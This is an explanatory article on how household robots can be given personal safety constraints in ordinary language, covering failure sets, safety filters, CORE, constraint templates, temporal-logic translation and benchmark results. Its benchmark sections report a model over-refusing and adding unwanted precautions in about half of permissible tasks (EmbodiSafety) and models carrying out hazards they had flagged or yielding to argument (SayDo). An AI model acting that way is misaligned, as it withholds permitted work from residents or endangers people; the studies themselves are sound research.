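# Telling a Home Robot What to Avoid: Personal Safety Constraints Given in Natural Language

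## Why some safety constraints can only be set in the home

A person who tells a household robot to "keep off the mat while I'm exercising" gives it a personal safety constraint, a limit on its behaviour that holds because of a particular person, home or moment, and that the manufacturer could not have known. Engineers set other limits during design, such as how hard an arm may push. Personal constraints reach the robot at deployment time, when it is in use in a real place after design and training have ended. Few users can program, so roboticists have turned to ordinary language to convey these constraints, and to models that connect the words with what the robot's cameras show.

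A designer writing the mat rule at the factory would need to know that this home has an exercise mat, where it is today, who "I" is, and when that person works out. A general built-in rule that the robot never drives onto exercise mats would be over-conservative, meaning that it would forbid more than the user meant and the robot would do less useful work. The same person probably wants the robot to vacuum the mat after the workout, and the neighbours may not mind a robot on theirs at any time. With no rule at all, the robot may drive up to someone's head while they are doing sit-ups.

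*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes nearly the same case in a simulated home. The resident wants the robot to avoid a floor mat and a set of barbells in the corner of a living room. The paper offers two possible reasons, that the person is working out there or that the person wants the mat to stay clean. Both reasons rule out the same patch of floor, but the first applies only until the workout ends.

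### Preset and personal constraints

For walls, the designer can write one rule for every buyer, "do not hit obstacles". A floor plan or the robot's own sensors provide the location of the walls in each home, so nobody has to tell the robot anything. Force limits and minimum distances from people need even less, because the designer can choose numbers that apply in any house. For a rug or an allergy, the designer either has no general rule to write or has one but doesn't know the fact about the household that would make it apply.

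| Constraint | What it depends on | What someone has to tell the robot | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | The building | Nothing, a map shows it | When builders move the wall |
| Limit on contact force | The human body | Nothing, engineers set it | Never |
| Expensive rug | What the owner values | That this rug is off limits | When the owner changes their mind |
| Coffee spill | The moment | Where it is, if the camera misses it | When someone mops it up |
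| Peanut allergy | The person | Who has it | Rarely |
| Sleeping child | The person and the moment | Which room to leave alone | When the child wakes |
| Mat during exercise | The home, the person and the moment | Which mat, and for how long | When the workout ends |

In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between physical and semantic safety. Physical safety means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of unsafe physical states, and engineers have decades of methods for it. Semantic safety depends on what things are and mean. Their examples of violations are serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and leaving a blanket on a space heater. They consider it infeasible to list all such constraints, and extremely hard even to define a set of states that captures both the shapes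 in a scene and their meaning.

A semantic constraint is not always personal, however. The blanket rule is semantic but holds in every home, so a manufacturer can try to train it in, and some robots can infer such rules unaided. The peanut rule is partly general and partly personal. A robot may well have learned that peanuts harm people with a peanut allergy, but general training data will not include the fact that the man in the back bedroom has one. The rug rule is entirely personal, since nothing about rugs in general makes driving over them harmful. A personal constraint can also be purely geometric, as when a wheelchair user asks the robot to stay two metres away.

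Sinha and colleagues describe their distinction as a spectrum. Semantic constraints depend more on context, and violating them tends to cause harm later, when the robot may not detect it. A robot that hits a wall registers the bump at once, but it registers nothing when it tracks dirt across a pale rug, and a dish it leaves on the wrong bedside table may cause damage an hour after it has gone.

### Why the map does not show them

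Most mobile robots navigate using SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), software that builds a map from sensor readings while tracking the robot's position on it. The robot can extract an occupancy map from this, which marks obstacles and free space. A rug counts as free space because it lies flat and the wheels can cross it. Santos and colleagues chose their test objects for this reason. They note that geometry alone does not distinguish rugs, a workout mat or even weights from free space, and that these objects become constraints because of their subjective value to a person.

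Better sensing solves only part of the problem. With a colour camera and a good recognition model, a robot can tell a rug from bare boards. But one of two rugs with the same size and pattern may be an heirloom and the other a cheap copy, and the owner may want the robot to clean the copy and never touch the heirloom. Only the owner can tell the robot which rug to avoid.

Homes also keep changing. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) contrast them with research labs and factory floors, where people control how objects and obstacles are arranged. In a household, whether the next action is safe can depend on an object's contents, its material, what it touches or what happened to it earlier. In their example, a robot moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can follow a collision-free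 path and still pull the pitcher off the table. A check on the arm's clearance misses this hazard, even though it isn't a matter of personal taste. An inspection on the day of delivery would not have helped either, because the cord was probably somewhere else then.

### The basic terms

A *safety constraint* is a condition the robot must not violate whatever task it is doing, whereas a *preference* is something it may trade against other things. "I'd rather you didn't vacuum during breakfast" is a preference if the user would accept some noise to have a clean floor before guests arrive. The mat instruction is a constraint, because saving time never justifies driving into someone who is exercising. Software can end up treating a constraint as a preference. The route planner in the experiments by Santos and colleagues adds a penalty for distance from the goal to a high penalty for entering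 an obstacle. Because the obstacle penalty is finite, the planner may enter an obstacle if the detour around it is long enough.

That planner is an example of a *nominal policy*, the planner or learned controller that chooses actions for the task before any safety check. It takes the robot's current state (for a wheeled robot, its position and heading) and returns an action, such as a speed and a rate of turn. A *safety filter* between the nominal policy and the motors passes on safe actions and replaces unsafe ones while there is still time to brake or turn.

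The filter uses a *failure set*, $\mathcal{F}$, which is the set of robot states that violate a constraint. It can be written as $\mathcal{F} = \{s : g(s) \le 0\}$, where $s$ is a state and $g$ is a function that engineers choose. For the mat, $g(s)$ could be the robot's distance from the mat's edge, with a negative value when the robot is on the mat. The robot's position and heading don't indicate whether someone is exercising, so the failure set has to change when the workout starts and again when it stops.

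Santos and colleagues distinguish two versions of this set. The failure set in the person's mind is $\mathcal{F}^*$, and the set the robot has inferred is $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$. The filter can use only $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$, so if the person means the mat and the robot has marked off half the living room, the filter will keep the robot out of half the living room.

The robot needs *grounding* to get from words to a set of states. Grounding links an expression such as "the mat" to a particular object and region that the robot perceives. Much recent work does this with a *vision-language model* (VLM), which processes images and text together. Santos and colleagues used OWLv2, a VLM that takes a camera image and a phrase and draws a box around whatever in the image fits the phrase. Because it works from free descriptions, it doesn't need a fixed list of object types in advance.

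A *specification* is the structured form in which the robot stores a constraint. It may be a template with slots for the object, the person and the condition, or a formula in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about time. Two temporal logic operators, G and F, are common in robotics. G means "always", so G(¬on_rug) means that the robot is not on the rug now or at any later moment (the sign ¬ means "not"). F means "eventually", so F(at_charger) means that the robot is at its charger now or at some later moment. The operator F is unrelated to the failure set $\mathcal{F}$.

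The robot permanently violates the "always" formula if it spends even one second on the rug. It can't violate the "eventually" formula by delaying, because it might still go to its charger tomorrow, so a user who wants it there by ten o'clock has to add a deadline. Prohibitions therefore usually use G, the "always" operator. The mat instruction becomes G(exercising → ¬on_mat), which means that whenever the person is exercising, the robot is not on the mat. The formula is exact, but the robot still has to determine at each moment whether "exercising" is true. Tsai and colleagues note that the correctness of temporal methods in general depends on the chosen formula and on the events that the system observes.

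### What ISO 13482 requires of manufacturers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes a safety standard for robots that help people outside industry and medicine. The first edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers personal care robots, including the "mobile servant robot", which travels around and handles objects for people. The manufacturer and the supplier must identify the hazards of each design, estimate the risks, reduce them through safe design and protective measures, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. An annex gives an explicitly incomplete list of typical hazards. Manufacturers must also consider wrong decisions by the robot, differences in users' knowledge and physical condition, and unexpected floor surfaces.

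All of this applies to a robot design, and one design may go into a hundred thousand homes. An analyst can list "damage to floor coverings" as a hazard and foresee that some buyers will own rugs they prize, but cannot specify which rug, or that a toddler naps in the study on weekdays. The standard leaves room for such facts. It includes people, domestic animals and property among the things to protect, and the kinds of pets and property can depend on the robot's intended use. It also defines a "restricted space", whose boundaries may be set by markers on the floor or by software limits in the robot's internal map. A no-go area over a prized rug would fit that definition, but someone in the home has to say where it goes.

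The manufacturer is still responsible for how the robot handles household rules. A robot that mishears an instruction, or draws the boundary around the wrong mat, has a fault that will recur from house to house, and the manufacturer can analyse and test for it before selling the robot. The hazard analysis can examine how the robot receives household rules even though it cannot contain the rules themselves. Preset limits also have gaps, since no exhaustive and internationally recognised data existed on how much impact causes pain or injury when the 2014 edition came out.

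ISO is preparing a second edition of the standard. The draft it circulated for comment, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), extends the standard to service robots in homes and businesses, drops the clauses on robots that carry people, and adds clauses on cyber security and data protection. Two other changes affect how the standard applies to rugs and mats. The 2014 scope includes domestic animals and property where appropriate, while the draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety". The draft also excludes cleaning robots already covered by certain electrotechnical standards, which would exclude many robot vacuums, the robots most likely to encounter an exercise mat today. The final text may differ on both points.

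The final draft of ISO's *Robotics* entered formal approval on 24 July 2025, and the ISO catalogue lists it as the replacement for the 2014 edition. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), an article of 21 September, describes the draft as still unpublished and at the final approval stage, so the 2014 edition is apparently still current. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027 whether or not the new edition has been published.

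### The path of an instruction

The robot's software first turns the spoken instruction about the mat into a specification, such as the formula above with "exercising" and "on_mat". Grounding then links "mat" to an object in the camera image and that object to a region of the floor, which joins the failure set for the duration of the workout. The planner goes around this region, and the safety filter intervenes if the planner does not. The user also needs to check that the robot's constraint is the one they intended. One method is back-translation, in which the robot turns its specification back into ordinary words, ideally before it moves. Finally, the robot stores the constraint with its condition, so that the rule applies again during tomorrow's workout but the robot can clean the mat in between. Any step can fail even if the previous one succeeded. Tsai and colleagues follow a similar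 chain for a robot that carries a hot drink past a person or a dog, and in one of their failures the robot interprets the request correctly but works from a rule that omits the dog.

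## What a robot can work out for itself and what it must be told

A robot that could infer every constraint from what it sees would not need the user to state any. There is a good case for trying to build one, because people leave most safety rules unsaid and could not list them all. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen expects it not to mix bleach with ammonia, but doesn't think to say so.

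In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) present CORE, the most direct alternative to user-stated constraints. They object that earlier language-based systems, including the one by Santos and colleagues, need a user who knows the place well enough to name the things in it. CORE's operator gives only general guidance before the robot sets out, such as telling it to behave safely in whatever context it meets, and a VLM works out the specific rules along the way.

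### How CORE gets from an image to a rule

The VLM receives a camera image and a long prompt. The prompt describes five kinds of things to look for: physical obstacles, signs of a hazard, things a robot should not approach closely for social reasons, barriers that mark off prohibited space, and surfaces meant for travel. It names no objects from the robot's surroundings, so the VLM has to recognise that a yellow sign on the floor is a sign of a hazard. It then combines the things it has found with four spatial operators:

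- ON(floor) picks out a surface meant for travel.
- NEAR(desk) picks out an object that the robot could hit.
- AROUND(wet_floor_sign) picks out the sign and the area surrounding it.
- BETWEEN(cone) picks out the area that a row or ring of cones closes off.

The VLM labels each of these expressions as safe or unsafe and writes a short justification, which improves its answers. On 100 test images, Gemma 3 27B, the VLM Ravichandran and colleagues chose, correctly predicted 91% of the safe regions and 85% of the unsafe ones. Those figures fell to 61% and 77% when they removed the written reasoning from its output.

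Next comes grounding. A segmentation model, which marks the pixels belonging to a named thing, finds the floor, the desk and the sign in the image. ON and NEAR use exactly those pixels. AROUND widens the patch by a fixed number of pixels, and BETWEEN fills the shape that a rubber band would make if stretched around all the cones. The software then removes every unsafe pixel from the safe ones:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{safe}} = \Big(\bigcup_j \mathcal{I}_j^{\text{safe}}\Big) \setminus \Big(\bigcup_k \mathcal{I}_k^{\text{unsafe}}\Big)$$

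The margin in AROUND is a number of pixels, so its width on the floor depends on how far away the sign is. None of the four operators takes a distance in metres, so CORE could not store a wheelchair user's request that the robot stay two metres away.

Depth readings place the pixels on a grid of the floor with squares 20 centimetres wide. Each square collects safe and unsafe observations as the robot moves, and counts as safe if at least half of them were safe. From the grid, the software computes $h(x)$, which works like the earlier $g$: it is the distance from the robot's position $x$ to the nearest edge of the safe area, and negative outside it. The safety filter picks the command $u$ closest to the nominal policy's command $u_{\text{nom}}$ that keeps the robot from approaching the edge too fast:

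$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -0.25\,h(x)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the distance changes. Two metres from the edge, the robot may approach it at up to half a metre per second. At 40 centimetres the limit falls to 10 centimetres per second, and at the edge the robot may not move outwards. Control engineers call $h$ a control barrier function.

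### How well it worked

Ravichandran and colleagues simulated a warehouse, a hospital and an outdoor residential area, and ran twelve tasks five times each. In six tasks, the nominal policy was designed to steer the robot where it should not go: into a coned-off area, to within a metre of a working forklift, into the area around a wet-floor sign, close to a person, over a kerb and across grass. The other six were harmless, and the filter was supposed to let the robot continue. Every version used the same filter and differed only in where its rules came from.

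| Source of the rules | All 60 runs | Harmless runs completed | Violations prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| True constraints, given beforehand in language | 98.3% | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE, from camera images | 95.0% | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Generic rules, written beforehand by a language model | 55.0% | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Geometry alone | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |

CORE failed in three of the 60 runs. In two, the VLM named a constraint too late, and in the other, noise in the depth readings made the robot detect an obstacle that wasn't there. On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 runs (86.6%), compared with 15 for geometry alone. Most of the four failures came from missing an object or putting a constraint in the wrong place. In one, the VLM wrote a rule so strict that the robot could not take a safe route.

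The generic rules did badly because the language model wrote them without seeing the building. That makes them a poor substitute for rules from a resident, who knows the building well, though Ravichandran and colleagues present this version as similar to earlier work with rules fixed in advance. The top row is closer to what a resident could provide, and it had the best results. It beat CORE by only two runs, though, so a robot with a good VLM gains little from being told about hazards like these.

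### What the camera cannot show

A robot can see a wet-floor sign but not an allergy, a sore shoulder or what a rug is worth to its owner. All of CORE's unsafe tasks had a visible cue, so its results do not show that users no longer need to tell robots what to avoid.

The limit also follows from the mathematics of CORE's safety guarantee. If each look at a scene independently reveals an unsafe region with probability $m$, the probability that $k$ looks all miss it is $(1-m)^k$. With $m = 0.5$, the probability of missing it in five looks is about 3%. For an heirloom rug that looks like a cheap one, $m$ is zero, so the probability of missing it is still 1 after a thousand looks. Ravichandran and colleagues assume in their proof that $m$ is above zero within the sensor's range, and they set aside a separate share of the risk for contexts that the VLM cannot read. They calculated that at least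 90% of journeys would be safe, with a third of the remaining 10% reserved for such contexts. That allowance may be fair in a hospital corridor, but it would be far too small in a home where half the restrictions depend on facts that no camera can pick up.

A robot can work out for itself only part of what it needs to know about the exercise mat. A camera can show someone doing sit-ups, and AROUND(person) would keep the robot away from them without any instruction. But if the person gets up for a glass of water, the robot sees an empty mat on an ordinary floor and may drive across it. It will also do so if the person wanted it to avoid the mat to keep the mat clean. CORE discards measurements from within three metres because nearby objects block the camera's view, so it would also learn almost nothing new inside a small bedroom.

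Researchers who study personal facts directly usually supply them in words. *PersONAL* (2025) is a benchmark of more than 2,000 episodes in over 30 photorealistic homes, where a robot must carry out requests such as finding Lily's backpack. A written description states who owns which object, because nothing about a backpack identifies its owner. Even with that description, the systems tested performed much worse than people. *PSG-Agent* (2025) covers software agents rather than robots, but its test cases also depend on personal facts, since the same request can be safe for one user and unsafe for another, depending on the user's profile.

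### How good common-sense judgement is

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks, which began in 2025, are the best-known tests of how reliably current models apply the rules that do hold in every home. For the image set listed in TensorFlow as *asimov multimodal manual val*, people took photographs and wrote instructions so that a robot needs the picture to tell whether it should obey.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which tests models on scenarios based on injury reports from American hospitals. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models of September 2025, picked the most likely injury from a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. Judging how a proposed action would change the risk was harder, with a best score of 74%. When the danger appeared in a video, accuracy fell by 27 percentage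 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5.

Another part of ASIMOV-2.0 tests whether models can apply a limit given in words, for example that the robot cannot lift more than 20 kilograms, by pointing to objects in a picture that respect it. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. These results are not directly comparable with the 98.3% that CORE's filter achieved with stated rules, because the tasks differ. A segmentation model can find the forklift in "Stay away from the forklift", whereas a weight limit requires the model to estimate weights from a photograph. An instruction helps most when it supplies the missing fact and the robot only has to look for something visible.

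Google has since extended the series. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises tasks it cannot do and asks for a person's help when unsure. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's new reasoning model for robots beats its predecessor and rival models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The highest score in the series is on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, released in November 2026, where Gemini 4 Argon scored 99.5% against 82% for the earlier model, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026). However, that test measures resistance to disguised dangerous orders, which is a different problem from accommodating a resident's sore shoulder.

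*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a broader test from the same month, leaves more room for improvement. It has 1,632 tasks set in homes, workplaces and public spaces. In each, a model must choose the right kind of response (such as going ahead, refusing, asking or adding a precaution), identify the risk and propose a workable next step. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got all three right in 56.1% of tasks with a single image and 61.5% of those with a sequence of images. It chose the right kind of response in 72.6% of single-image tasks, while the majority vote of three human experts matched the reference answer in 94.0% of a sample.

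Claude Opus 5.5 erred heavily towards caution. It went ahead in only 4.6% of the single-image tasks that called for a refusal, a question or a precaution, but it chose something else in 49.2% of the tasks where it could have gone ahead. A household robot with this habit would rarely hurt anyone, but it would keep imposing restrictions that nobody in the home wanted. Its owner would need a way to tell it what is allowed as well as what is forbidden.

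A robot may also recognise a hazard and go ahead anyway. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models harmless-sounding requests in hazardous scenes, such as moving a knife off a chopping board when the only free surface is a child's toy box. The model's input always included the information that revealed the hazard. The models chose the hazardous action in 14% of cases when asked in a chat what a robot should do, but carried it out in 47% when controlling a simulated arm. The increase came from the three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The three closed models showed no measurable change. In 73% of all unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before going ahead.

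This supports CORE's design, in which the VLM only writes the rule and a separate filter enforces it. The enforcement step caused none of CORE's failures, in simulation or on the real robot. Alt also had a scripted operator argue with models that declined, without adding any information about the hazard. The models gave way about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat, so users may be able to talk a robot out of necessary restrictions as well as needless ones.

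All these tests tend to leave out the cases in which a resident would have to tell the robot what to avoid. Jindal and colleagues had five people label each injury scenario and dropped the scenarios on which they disagreed too much. Cui and colleagues removed examples without the necessary visual evidence. Both steps are sensible for a benchmark, which needs a correct answer. But strangers looking at a photograph of a rug will not agree that the robot must stay off it, so a resident's rule about the rug would be filtered out.

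### Constraints from context in caregiving

Robots that feed or wash people work closer to the body, where personal facts matter more. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes E2-CARE, a system that adapts a caregiving robot's movements to its surroundings. It maintains a graph of the objects and people in the home, where they are, and the robot's own parts, including any tool it is holding. A language model reads the relevant part of the graph and writes constraints. For example, if someone is watching television while being fed, the arm should stay out of the space between them and the screen.

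E2-CARE separates hard constraints from soft ones. Engineers set the hard constraints in advance, such as joint limits and a minimum distance from people. The language model writes only the soft ones, and the controller may relax them at a cost. For each soft constraint $i$, it adds an allowance $s_i \ge 0$:

$$\dot h_i \ge -\alpha(h_i) - s_i$$

Here $\alpha$ is a function that sets how fast the robot may approach the limit, like the factor 0.25 in CORE. The controller keeps the sum of the squared allowances small while staying close to the planned motion. Hard constraints have no allowance. In the terms used earlier, the soft constraints are preferences.

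E2-CARE also takes the user's own wishes in ordinary language, so even a system built to read context relies partly on being told. Its language model turns these wishes into soft constraints. If someone says that their left shoulder must not bear any weight, the robot can trade that off against finishing the wash, but it can't break the minimum distance set at the factory. This design is reasonable for a preference such as keeping the view of the television clear, but a painful shoulder needs a constraint that is both personal and hard, and E2-CARE has no way to create one.

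When the language model was given a perfect graph of the scene, 86% to 91% of the constraints it wrote were valid, depending on the task, and it wrote 89% to 95% of the constraints it should have. Wu and colleagues then ran the whole system in 130 simulated homes and measured how much of the time the robot satisfied all its constraints at once. This ranged from 96.1% for feeding someone in front of the television to 65.9% for washing someone in bed. Perfect perception would have raised the last figure only to 73.5%, so better cameras would not prevent most of the violations in that task.

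Three outside annotators decided which constraints were correct in these simulations, and they could not have known about a user's personal conditions, such as a shoulder problem. In trials with real robots, people rated E2-CARE higher for social dining than a version without constraints. However, each scenario had only five participants, aged 20 to 26, so the trials provide little evidence about the older people who are likely to need such a robot.

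### Drawing, showing, pushing and saying

When a person has to supply the missing fact, they can do it with a sentence or in another way. The best method for a home depends on which restrictions its residents would choose, and none of the evaluations above began by asking residents. If people mostly want to keep the robot off certain areas of the floor, a drawing on a map may be enough.

Many robot vacuums build a map of the home and show it in a phone app, where the owner can draw a rectangle or a line that the robot must not cross. This no-go zone has an exact shape, and the owner can easily see what the robot has stored. It works well for an expensive rug that never moves. But the zone usually belongs to a place on the map and not to the rug, so if someone drags the rug to the other side of the room, the robot keeps avoiding the old spot. A zone also doesn't record a reason or a person,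 so it can't express a peanut allergy. The owner could draw a zone over an exercise mat before each workout and delete it afterwards, but that is more trouble than moving the robot.

In a demonstration, the person steers the robot through a task or guides its arm. This suits things that are hard to describe, such as the angle of a spoon or how gently to turn someone's wrist. It is a weak way to forbid anything. If $D$ is the set of states the robot passes through while a careful person guides it, the robot learns only that none of them is in the person's failure set:

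$$D \cap \mathcal{F}^* = \varnothing$$

Any forbidden set that doesn't overlap $D$ fits this evidence, from the empty set to everything in the house outside $D$. A path that curves around the mat may mean that the mat is off limits, or that the person likes to keep close to the wall. More demonstrations narrow the choice, but the robot still has to guess why the person never went to the remaining places. Some forbidden acts, such as giving peanuts to someone with an allergy, are also too dangerous to demonstrate.

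A physical correction, such as pushing the robot's arm away, gives the robot information at the moment it goes wrong. The person needs no vocabulary or map, and the direction of the push indicates which way is better. But the robot has to make the mistake, or nearly make it, before anyone can correct it, and the person has to be within reach and strong enough to push. Someone halfway through a sit-up would find this hard, as would many people who need a caregiving robot. The reason for a push is also unclear, since a push away from the shoulder could mean "too close", "too fast" or "not today".

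Language can express details that the other methods leave out. "Keep off the mat while I'm exercising" includes an object, a person and a condition that ends the rule, and the speaker can add a reason or an exception. A sentence can also cover things that are not in the room, so before anyone has bought peanuts, a daughter can tell the robot never to give them to her father. Language is poor at describing shape and distance. "Stay back a bit" doesn't specify a distance, and "that corner" doesn't specify a boundary, but the owner could quickly show both by pointing on a map. An app could let the owner draw the area and say when the rule applies. Without a drawing, the robot has to work out the object, the boundary and the condition from the words and its own sensors.

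## From a sentence to a constraint the robot can use

The language model that turns the instruction into a specification may add a distance that the user never gave. Even if the specification is correct, the perception software that finds the region may apply it to the wrong one.

### Filling in a template

Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, built a system for wheeled robots around a template with five fields: the type of constraint, the object it refers to, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum rate of turn. A language model, GPT-4o in their experiments, fills in the template using the instruction, a definition of the fields, a description of what the robot can do and a few worked examples. The robot stores these constraints, up to a fixed maximum number, and enforces them all at once.

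Feng and colleagues sort instructions into three classes. A spatial exclusion, such as "avoid the swimming pool", keeps the robot out of a region, out from under an object, or a set distance away from an object. A kinematic constraint slows the robot down, either everywhere or near a particular object. An abstract intent, such as "be quiet around the bed", doesn't specify a boundary or a speed, so the language model has to supply them.

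The table fills in the template for the bed and mat instructions. The values are illustrative and did not come from GPT-4o.

| Field | "Be quiet around the bed" | "Keep off the mat while I'm exercising" |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Abstract intent | Spatial exclusion |
| Object | Bed | Exercise mat |
| Buffer distance | 1.0 m (invented) | 0 m (invented) |
| Maximum speed | 0.2 m/s (invented) | No limit |
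| Maximum rate of turn | 0.5 rad/s (invented) | No limit |
| What the template leaves out | Noise | "While I'm exercising" |

The language model would have to invent every number in the table. One metre may be far too little for a light sleeper, who might have meant the whole bedroom. A buffer of zero takes "off" literally, but someone doing star jumps reaches well past the edge of the mat. The template also has no field for noise, so a request for quiet becomes a request to move slowly, but a robot vacuum moving past a bed at 0.2 metres per second can still wake the person in it.

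If the user gives a number, as in "keep 0.25 m away from cars", the model only has to copy it. The buffer field can hold the wheelchair user's two metres, which CORE could not store. The template also shows the invented numbers, so a person could check them and change one metre to three.

Feng and colleagues tested the language model, GPT-4o, by giving it 12 instructions from their simulations, five times each. It produced a correct constraint straight away in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. It never stored a wrong constraint without asking, which would have been the most dangerous outcome.

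This evidence is encouraging but thin. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, and testing 12 sentences five times each is much less informative than testing 60 sentences once each. If the effective sample size is 12, finding no silent errors is compatible with an error rate $p$ of up to about 22%, the value at which $(1-p)^{12} = 0.05$. The paper also gives no criterion for judging sentences that contain no number, so it is unclear what would have counted as a wrong distance from the bed.

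People outside a laboratory phrase rules less neatly. The sentences in HazardWorld, a 2021 benchmark, came from online workers who were asked to explain a rule to another person in their own words. The rules concerned a simulated grid of lava, water and grass. Some workers allowed a limited number of steps on the water, and others wrote that touching water would make the grass dangerous. Feng and colleagues' template has no field for either kind of rule. An undergraduate also had to remove sentences that were off topic or unclear about what to avoid, and a household robot will hear many such sentences.

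One instruction that Feng and colleagues simulated is closer to ordinary speech. It is only a remark that fruit can fall from the trees, and the language model has to infer that the robot should not pass beneath them. In ten runs with this remark and a request to be extra careful near stairs, the robot never broke the intended rule, but it reached its goal in only six.

### What temporal logic can express

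With the template above, the robot would stay off the mat all day, even when the resident wants it vacuumed. The formula G(exercising → ¬on_mat) requires the robot to stay off the mat only while the resident is exercising. It is written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which treats time as a sequence of moments and also has an operator for "until", written U.

Roboticists were translating English into such formulas long before large language models. In 2008, Hadas Kress-Gazit, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas published a method for turning structured English, a restricted set of sentence forms, into robot controllers. A toolkit called LTLMoP followed in 2010. Restricting the sentences makes translation reliable, but Newcomb and Ochoa point out in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) that the writer then has to learn the permitted forms and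 the assumptions behind them. People who only want to protect a rug are unlikely to do this.

"Until" allows a rule to outlast the event that triggered it. In an example from Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, a robot that comes to a certain street must then stay out of a parking lot until it reaches a certain house. The same pattern gives another version of the mat rule:

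$$G(\text{started} \rightarrow (\neg \text{on\_mat} \; U \; \text{finished}))$$

The two versions differ when the person gets up mid-workout for a glass of water. If the robot uses its camera to check whether "exercising" is true, G(exercising → ¬on_mat) lets it onto the mat as soon as the person walks away. The "until" version keeps it off until it gets a signal that the workout is over, such as a word from the user. Both formulas fit the spoken sentence, but the language model has to output one of them.

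The "until" version also requires the workout to end, because "a U b" in LTL holds only if b eventually comes true. The robot cannot make the user finish exercising, so a planner cannot guarantee the formula. Weak until, written W, drops this requirement and suits a prohibition better. However, if the user forgets to announce the end of the workout, the robot will stay off the mat indefinitely.

LTL can specify the order of events but not time limits. Signal temporal logic adds time limits and measured quantities such as distance. *From Language to Logic* (Sakano, Harrington and Xu, 2026) uses it in a design for outdoor robots, with rules such as staying two metres from trees and leaving grass within five seconds of entering it. Rules about fixed places go into the planner's map. A monitor checks the timed rules, both on the planned path and while the robot moves. In a home, "don't block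 the hallway for more than ten seconds" would go to the monitor, because the robot may still use every part of the hallway. The design is theoretical, though, and it assumes that the translation from language is correct.

Even with a formula, someone or something has to define "finished" and "on_mat", and defining "on_mat" means inventing numbers for a boundary and a margin. To follow the whole mat instruction, a robot therefore needs both the formula and the kind of information in the template.

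### How accurately models write the formulas

In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models translate household safety rules from English into logical formulas. Experts wrote general patterns, such as that an unplugged appliance must stay off until someone plugs it in again, and the researchers filled them in with objects from simulated homes. Human annotators wrote the rules in English. Each model received these English rules, the objects in the scene, their possible states and the terms it could use. A program then checked whether the model's formula was logically equivalent to the reference formula, so a formula written differently could still count as correct.

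| Model | All rules | Prohibitions | Ordering rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5% | 78.9% | 94.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 74.4% | 96.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | not given | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 50.2% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 36.7% | 99.3% |

Small models did far worse, and Llama 3.1 8B scored only 1.2%. The large models rarely made syntax errors. GPT-5.5 made none, but 28.4% of its formulas had a different meaning from the reference. These errors are hard to catch because a planner can follow a syntactically correct formula even when its meaning is wrong. Newcomb and Ochoa note that checking a formula against the original sentence takes expertise in formal methods, so showing the formula to a resident would not help unless the robot also translated it back into plain language.

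The models handled prohibitions less well than rules about order, which is a problem because most household constraints are prohibitions. Zhan and colleagues found that conditional prohibitions, such as keeping paper away from the stove while it is on, were harder for the models than unconditional ones. The model has to identify the condition, attach it to the right object and make the prohibition depend on it. The mat instruction is also a conditional prohibition.

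Some of the recorded errors may be harmless, however. One English rule forbids placing a fire source next to something flammable, but its reference formula lists the flammable object first. A model that followed the sentence's word order would swap the two, and the checking program would mark the answer wrong unless it treats "A next to B" and "B next to A" as the same. Differences like this could help explain why GPT-5 scored 99.3% on ordering rules but only 36.7% on prohibitions, even though many prohibitions have a simpler structure. Newcomb and Ochoa treated their own reference formulas only as guides, because one sentence often has several correct translations.

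Models released since then have done better, though they were tested on instructions from outside the home. In November 2026, Schön and colleagues reported results for Claude Opus 5.5 on three benchmarks, with GPT-6 Astra within three percentage points of it on each. Opus 5.5 correctly translated 91.0% of instructions for a robot that visits places and handles objects, and 97.2% for a rover that inspects a mine. It scored 74.0% on sentences with varied and often nested logic. The "until" version of the mat rule is also nested, with an "until" inside a condition inside an "always".

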